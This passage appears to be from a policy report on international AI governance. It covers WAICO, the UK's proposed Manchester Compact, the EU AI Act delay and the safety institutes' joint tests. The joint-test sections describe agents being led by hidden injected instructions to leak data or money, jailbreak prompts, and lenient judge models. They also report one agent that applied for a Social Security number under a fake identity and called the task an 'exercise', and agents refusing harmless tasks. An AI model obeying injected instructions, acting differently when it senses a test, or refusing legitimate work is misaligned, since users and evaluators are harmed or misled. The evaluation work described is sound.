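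Both bodies have narrow mandates. The panel has a three-year mandate and does not write rules. The Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, so unless governments renew it, the panel will outlast the forum it was meant to inform. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. One expert at the Brookings discussion saw a more modest role for the UN in coordinating existing institutions.

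### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Paris signatories had named that conference as one place to follow up on their commitments. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions.

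On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more signed at the end of the month. By November, China counted 38 founding members.

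Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes:

- to develop AI centred on people and available to all
- to expand cooperation and create an open, non-discriminatory environment for AI development
- to narrow the gap in access to AI
- to address AI's risks together and promote safe, secure and trustworthy systems

The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, and coordinating members' "governance rules and technical standards". The wording on standards could eventually make WAICO relevant to safety testing, but it does not oblige members to test anything.

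A council of all members makes WAICO's decisions. Two-thirds of them must be present, and they decide by consensus if possible, otherwise by two-thirds of those voting. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could carry a decision. But the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, Magliveras points out, two could meet and one could decide if the other abstained. He thinks the low threshold guarantees an early start but leaves WAICO's future in doubt if few others ratify. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first to ratify.

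The full membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Malaysia and, among the later signatories, Iran and Vietnam. Serbia, Belarus and Georgia are the only members that SESEC classes as European. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU state are absent. Singapore is also absent, although most of its neighbours have joined.

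China presents WAICO as a response to demand from poorer countries. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the proposal as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide". Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that after China ratified the agreement, a foreign ministry spokesperson promised practical cooperation and capacity-building for those countries.

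Experts at the Brookings discussion called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western and few African participants. They were right about the West, but African countries made up ten of the first 29 signatories and 13 of the 37 by the end of July. Their stronger point was that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and run, than through diplomacy.

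CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) also finds little substance in the organisation so far, but suggests that it could matter. Veronika Blablová describes it as mostly a "container" for work that China already does with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through the models and infrastructure that members adopt rather than through documents. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged better testing. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. But he warns that an organisation that trains officials and convenes governments can gradually change what counts as good practice, which could come to include putting state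 control above human rights.

The charge of showmanship can be tested later against the promises Xi made at the launch. According to Blablová, they include AI training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. If these projects materialise and would not have existed otherwise, the charge is wrong. China's openness may also change. In July, Chinese laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) noted public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

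China's most specific offer on testing came from outside WAICO. At a UN telecommunications summit in Geneva the week before the signing, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks.

Analysts disagree about how far American policy caused this. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (2026) quotes the researcher Arindrajit Basu, who links China's push to the US retreat from setting norms. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects it instead to the progress of Chinese models. SESEC traces WAICO to an initiative that China announced in 2023, when Biden was president and the United States was helping to launch the safety summits, so China's ambition came before the change in US policy. That change may still have made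 recruitment easier. Blablová argues that rapidly changing US rules on access to frontier models make China look like the steadier partner.

Not every country has chosen between the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

### Whether wider membership weakened the wording

The main texts since 2023 compare as follows:

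| Text | Parties | United States | China | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | AI should be "safe"; praise for earlier summits |
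| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | "Secure" and "trustworthy"; no mention of safety or risk |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 38 countries | No | Yes | Members to address risks together and promote "safe" AI |

Group size alone is a poor explanation for how strong or detailed a summit declaration is. The largest group produced the weakest text, and the declarations became less detailed as the number of parties doubled between Bletchley and Paris. But in Seoul, the larger group of ministers was more specific about dangerous capabilities than the smaller group of leaders had been a day earlier. The Paris declaration also kept the word "safe" despite the larger number of signatories.

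American policy fits the pattern better. The United States signed texts about severe risk under Biden. Since January 2025, the texts it has not signed have mentioned safety, while the New Delhi declaration, which it signed, does not. The declaration's wording also resembles Washington's. Just Security observed that Trump's July 2025 plan never uses the term "AI safety" and recasts similar concerns as "interpretability, control, and robustness", among other phrases. The New Delhi declaration uses the phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI".

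This evidence is still circumstantial. India chose a theme of access and growth, and might have written much the same text if the United States had not taken part. France had already moved the summits towards jobs, energy and investment before the United States declined to sign. Comparing five documents with different hosts and purposes cannot separate these causes. The negotiating drafts would be better evidence than the final wording.

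### Whether any text changed what a state or company did

The best evidence that a summit changed behaviour is the pledge AI companies made in Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a safety framework in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit deadline arrived. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the pledge, so it did not prompt theirs. But the pledge named the companies, the document and the date, so missing the deadline would have been embarrassing.

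The Paris promise about the UN was also kept, but the Paris declaration probably contributed little. Governments had already made that promise in the Global Digital Compact, and a General Assembly resolution set up the two bodies. The New Delhi declaration contains no duty that a government could be shown to have broken.

WAICO differs in that its members will be legally required to pay annual contributions and give at least a year's notice before leaving. These obligations help keep the organisation running but do not yet affect how anyone builds or tests AI.

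The refusals to sign at Paris were also a poor guide to what governments did later. Britain kept its AI Security Institute, one of the leading public testers of frontier models. The American government declined to join 58 other countries in calling for "safe" AI, but later signed testing agreements with three more developers. Governments seem to sign declarations that suit what they already plan to do, so a signature is better evidence of a government's diplomacy than of its safety work.

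### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain now wants a more substantive agreement. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global deal (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that nations should rally behind one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

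The government hopes to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The proposal draws on a warning from the AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute said there was no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

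The G20 has some advantages over the earlier forums. It includes the United States, China and the EU, and it is far smaller than the group that met in New Delhi. The core principle, human control of AI, may also be easy to agree on. In its account of the November meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

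Independent checks will be harder because outside evaluators need access to the model, and the American government, which opposes robust regulation, relies on voluntary access and classified benchmarks. The G20 works by consensus, so one determined member can reduce the compact to its opening principle. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

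Burnham has also chosen to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for this order is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law alone would give Britain limited power over them. But Britain will be asking other governments to support independent checks that its own law does not require, and slow negotiations could also delay the dedicated law.

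## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

The independent checks in Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would work across borders only if evaluators in different countries could run the same test and get the same result. The International Network has worked on this since November 2024, and its first joint test showed how hard it is.

### What the founders promised

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Each takes part through its AI safety institute or a government office that does similar work.

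In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the members planned to work together in four areas:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly including joint tests and the exchange of results from national evaluations
- shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test
- the inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development

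The members qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share anything. They also said their institutes help people understand AI's risks and "suggest solutions to address those risks".

The founders announced a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI. NIST's fact sheet on the launch includes both, along with the findings of a first joint test.

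### One model, three scores

In that test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each evaluated Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. They used public benchmarks that the model had probably mastered already, because they wanted to compare their methods and did not expect to learn much about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the test.

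One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the same model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans measured an accuracy of 96.4% and the British 94.8%, but Singapore measured 89.9%, an error rate nearly three times the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the differences to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After they aligned these two settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

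The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes scored it with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of what the model gave that was right) and recall *R* (the share of the right answer that it gave):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The British institute measured 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the American institute 82.7. This time no team had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a determined user could get. Both measurements are legitimate, but an evaluator who used the British method on one model and the American method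 on an identical copy would find a gap of more than nine points.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

The institutes brought in native speakers for the second test, in February 2025. Singapore led the main part, which tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The ten languages included English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards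 were usually slightly stronger in English, but on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

A third model also graded the answers. Evaluators often use such "judge" models because human grading is slow and expensive. In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time, and in Japanese 18.9% of the time. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge rated this answer acceptable, but the human annotator did not.

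People can also apply different standards. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt used T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" to test respect for copyright, but Eliot's work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Better translation won't solve this problem, because an answer that breaks the law in one member country may be harmless in another.

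### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third joint test, published in July 2025, was about AI agents. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, calls it the largest the members had run. Singapore led one of its two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the other, on cybersecurity.

The first strand used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated software tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to send away private data or money, and the agent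 had to ignore that instruction. The rest were harmless but careless requests, such as asking the agent to post a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

The agents passed about 40% of the time in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall. Model A, a large model whose weights are not public, passed 33% to 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B, a smaller, downloadable model, passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. The highest pass rates in the previous test, which involved only conversation, were about 99%.

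The pass rate mixes safety with competence. An agent failed if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless task or could not work its tools on a careless request. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Tasks that the annotators could not assess still counted in the total, which lowered the rate further. A pass rate of 40% therefore does not mean that the agents did harm in the other 60% of cases, and an agent that handled its tools better could pass more often without better safeguards.

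The sample was also small, with one run of 156 tasks for each model in each language. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of about ±8 percentage points around a pass rate of 40% (1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156)). Small differences between languages may therefore be due to chance.

### How much the grader and the settings matter

Two judge models graded the agents alongside the human annotators. One judge's grades differed from the humans' in about 23% of cases on average and the other's in about 28%, usually because the judge was too lenient. Both judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted starting the task as a failure, but a judge sometimes passed these agents because they had not finished it.

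If humans would pass an agent on 40% of its tasks, and every disagreement came from the judges being more lenient, the first judge would pass it on 63% and the second on 68%. The real distortion was smaller, since some disagreements came from the judges being stricter, and in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans overall. But the average gap between Model A and Model B was also 23 points, so a laboratory that graded the better agent by hand and the worse one with a lenient judge could find them about equally safe.

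In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU institutes examined which test settings affect the results. They ran two other models on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench and InterCode, with ten attempts at each challenge and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Then they changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and neither rewording the instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, because Cybench was much harder than InterCode.

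The way evaluators count repeated attempts can greatly affect the results. On InterCode, one model solved 45 of the 79 challenges in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 39. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its average score is 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The first figure matters to a company that needs reliable software, and the second to anyone worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

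Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperatures while Model F hardly changed, perhaps because other settings already limited how random Model F could be. In its shorter summary, UK AISI swaps the two models' results, so anyone who relied on it would adjust the wrong model.

Together, the three tests support common methods, but not for every detail. Evaluators could agree on who grades, what counts as success and how a program parses the answer, and leave much of the rest open if they record what they did. However, nobody could have known beforehand that answer parsing would matter in the first test and the wording of instructions would not in the third.

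### The absence of the United States

The United States did not take part in the third test, and the organisers gave no reason in the summary or the full report. The American role had already shrunk. The US institute helped lead the first test under President Biden, but Vij and colleagues do not list the United States among the participants in the multilingual part of the second. The only recorded American contribution to that test was some input on the cybersecurity analysis.

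This decline coincided with the change of administration, and the third test's results came out about a month after CAISI was created. A political decision, a staff shortage or a badly timed reorganisation could explain the absence. The organisers published nothing that favours one explanation over the others.

But the United States did not leave the Network. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those represented at the members' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The Network published the third test's results to accompany that meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The cybersecurity teams also used CAISI's version of Cybench.

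The other nine members went ahead without the Americans. If governments were competing to do less safety work, some might have used the American absence as an excuse to drop out too.

### Who ran the tests, and who supplied the languages

Taking part in a test is different from being able to carry one out. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the reports on all three tests and recorded what each institute did. They separate authority over design, such as choosing the tasks and the scoring, from authority over infrastructure, which includes computing power and access to the models. The table gives the number of tests in which each institute played a given part:

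| Institute | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led all or part | Any recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

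The institutes that led a test also ran the models. Kenya's role grew from annotating Kiswahili answers in the second test to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada, a much richer country, also played a supporting role. It supplied translation, annotation and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, and there is no record of it running a model.

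Adan and colleagues also point out that the judge models in the third test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the Network and Kenya had no control over the scoring, so the people most likely to notice bad grades in these languages had the least say over the judge models.

The researchers worked from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and they acknowledge that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. There is also a good technical reason to have one institute run all the models, since the first test showed how easily separate runs produce different results. But the institutes found Singapore's parsing problem only because three of them had run the same test. If one institute runs all the models, the others can't catch that sort of mistake. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant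 get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would cost more, but the institutes could still check each other's results.

### New names and a narrower mission

In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network did the same and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, the trade journalists Hersey and Yoo (2025) treated the Network's change as part of a trend.

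The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and uses the word "safety" only in the old name. It names Britain as the Network's coordinator and presents public trust mainly as a condition for adopting AI.

NIST was blunter about the American government's purposes, writing in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

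The network's members have kept much of its founding mission, including the work on common testing practices and the attention to differences between languages. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. One is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently across them. Others concern clear objectives, repeatable methods and honest reporting of uncertainty.

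Risk has become a smaller part of the members' work. The new description of that work leaves out both synthetic content, which had more than $11 million in funding when the network was founded, and suggesting solutions to AI's risks. In 2024 the members issued a joint statement on how to assess risk. In 2026 they listed as an open question whether an evaluation should use a "risk model" at all, meaning an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm.

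The Network now also writes for outside evaluators whom businesses and governments might hire to decide whether to adopt an AI system.

### The first guidance

The members of the Network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, completed their first guidance around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) builds on the CAISI draft, NIST AI 800-2, and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail. The Network's main addition is more specific advice on elicitation.

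For example, evaluators should divide a benchmark's questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for trying things out, 70 to 80% for refining prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% kept unseen until the final run. An evaluator who refines prompts on the same questions used for the final score may only have found prompts that suit those questions. The Network calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, though it treats the percentages as a rule of thumb.

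Other advice addresses problems seen in the joint tests. Evaluators should compare a judge model's grades with human ones on a representative sample, run several trials of each question and keep full logs. They should also look for models that find the answers online, or that behave differently because they recognise a test. In the third joint test, an agent was asked to create a fake identity and apply for a US Social Security number. It did so, and called the task an "exercise".

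The Network's guidance is narrow in scope. It leaves out red teaming, agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. The multilingual strand of the second joint test measured safeguards and the third joint test measured agents, so the guidance excludes most of what the members tested together in 2025. Shared interpretation was one of the Network's four founding aims, but without guidance on it, two governments can follow the same procedure, get the same score and still disagree about whether it is a reason to worry.

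By relying on an American draft, the Network gets a detailed text that the United States already supports, and CAISI gets its methods adopted abroad, in line with its orders on international standards. The other members changed some of the draft, but they are working from a starting point that Washington chose.

### Which results to share

The members also left open how much evaluators should publish. Several institutes have since written about the Network's open questions, and Canada's took this one. Its answer, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry department, recommends openness by default, with three exceptions:

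- test questions that contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon
- methods that got past a model's safeguards
- part of any test set, because later models may train on published questions

The last exception is hard to apply. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the Canadian institute thinks only holding back a large share of the test would help much. Evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be.

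The Canadian institute suggests giving different readers different levels of detail. The public would get a description of the test and its limits, trusted bodies such as the Network's members could receive sensitive findings under controls, and developers would learn about the weaknesses in their own models. This arrangement is sensible but only a proposal, and the Network's founding text left any exchange of national results to each member's judgement. Classified work, such as the NSA's cyber benchmarks, would be even harder to share this way.

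The organisers of the second joint test named the two models they tested but did not say which scores belonged to which, and the organisers of the third did not name any models. Withholding these details may have made it easier for governments to cooperate without embarrassing a company. It also means that customers can't use the results to choose a safer product, and that outsiders can't repeat the third test on the same models.

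### Retreat or survival

On one reading, the Network has retreated from safety. It dropped the word "safety" and narrowed its stated purpose, and its guidance mostly covers what models can do and leaves out whether their safeguards hold. Its output also supports this reading, since the members ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no later one published by October 2026.

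The other reading is that the technical work survived because the Network dropped "safety", a word the American government disliked, from its name. All ten members are still in the Network. The United States missed the third test, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied the basis for the guidance, even though its government rejects global governance of AI. The earlier work was also less about safety than the old name suggested, since the first test consisted of maths problems, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still call themselves safety institutes, and the Canadian one has written about weapons and jailbreaks since the Network changed its name.

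The second reading better explains why the United States is still in the network, but nobody has produced evidence that it would have left if the network had kept its old name. The American institute had already been working under its own new name for six months without leaving. The first reading is right that the agreed work became narrower, but the network's new name is a poor explanation for the lack of joint tests, since the last one was published five months before the network changed its name.

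UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. That would bring the Network's agreed methods closer to the risks its members were testing in 2025. A fourth joint test that covered safeguards, with the Americans running models again, would be stronger evidence for the second reading.

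## The European Union's delay of its AI Act and the work on European standards

The Network's testing guidance is voluntary. European standards are voluntary too, but some of them carry legal weight. In July 2026, the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act and gave delays to these standards as a main reason.

### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The postponed part covers high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These can include software used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act sets general requirements for these systems, and JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical detail. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.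 Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the text.

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out its duty to manage risk, which has four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from normal use and from foreseeable misuse.
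3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data collected after the software goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The company must test the software against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify which metrics to use or how much risk is acceptable.

JTC 21's draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), turns this into a procedure. It treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. The company first writes down its criteria for an acceptable risk. Suppose it finds that the software has learned from past hiring decisions to rank women lower. It estimates how often this would cost a qualified applicant an interview and how serious that is, and compares the result with its criteria. If the risk is too high, Article 9 requires the company to try redesigning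 the software first. The company then adds controls, such as a human check of rejected applications, for any risk that redesign cannot remove, and gives employers the information and training they need. Finally, it judges the remaining risk, hazard by hazard and overall, and keeps monitoring the software after sale.

If the Commission lists the finished standard, companies that follow it will receive a presumption of conformity. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two companies could set different limits for the same bias and both follow the standard. The presumption would therefore depend more on a sound process than on a particular level of safety.

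No company can rely on this standard yet. DIN, the German standards body, held a public consultation on the draft until 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The main dates are now:

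| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems classified by their use, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Other transparency rules, such as telling people they are using a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
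| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The deferral of 16 months that Tanner and colleagues mention applies to systems classified by their use. AI in regulated products got 12 months.

The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's proposal to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The proposal also gave existing systems six months to start marking AI-generated content. Parliament and the member states shortened this to four months and made the two latest dates fixed start dates. Companies now know when the high-risk duties begin, but the duties can't begin sooner if the standards are ready early.

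The delay will affect some products for much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off and made clear that one unit sold before the cut-off exempts later units of the same model. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

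The Omnibus also made permanent changes. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some AI in products from the high-risk category. Machinery moves to its own safety law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

Other changes, including the new ban, made the law stricter. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect these companies' premises, order access to their systems and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance.

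### The rules for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change Articles 53 and 55. Providers of general-purpose models must still document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also carry out the evaluations and other safety work in Article 55. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

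Most large developers have chosen to show compliance through the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties apply to all of these companies whether or not they signed.

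Parts of the code cover how a company is run. Commitment 8, for example, requires a provider to decide who oversees its most serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the division of responsibilities, the part it finds most in need of clarification, and offers providers a checklist.

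The code gives its signatories less legal protection than a listed standard would. In the recitals of the Omnibus, which give the reasons for the law, lawmakers state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and bring no presumption of conformity. A company making hiring software can therefore get more legal protection from a standard than OpenAI can from the code, although a frontier model may be able to do far more damage. Still, the rules for these models are in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

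### Why the EU delayed

In the Omnibus's recitals, the European Union attributes the AI Act's delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and arrangements for checking products. It says these problems made compliance more expensive than expected, and that the Omnibus does not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks.

The standards for the AI Act were due in August 2025, but that April CEN and CENELEC said the work would run into 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation and governance. The experts had to choose between meeting the deadline and getting the technical content right. The quality management standard, the most advanced of the set, then failed its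 first vote. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), too few national members supported the draft, and the consultation produced 1,288 comments.

The late standards did not make a delay inevitable, because companies can comply with the Act without them, though Smith points out that this is more complex and costly. The Commission had spoken of "alternative solutions" as early as April 2025, Kroet reported, and by January 2026 it was drafting interim guidelines, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Such guidelines could have partly made up for the late standards, but not for the missing national authorities.

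Concern for competitiveness better explains the permanent changes, such as the weaker duty on staff training, because lateness can't explain those either. The recitals mention competitiveness only once, when discussing companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product safety law, but they often mention the burden on small and medium-sized firms. European businesses had also lobbied hard. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the eventual delay.

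The United States put trade pressure on the EU over its digital rules, but the effect of that pressure is harder to establish. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules, a few days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The EU also joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in late June 2026, between the European Parliament's vote on the Omnibus and the member states' final approval.

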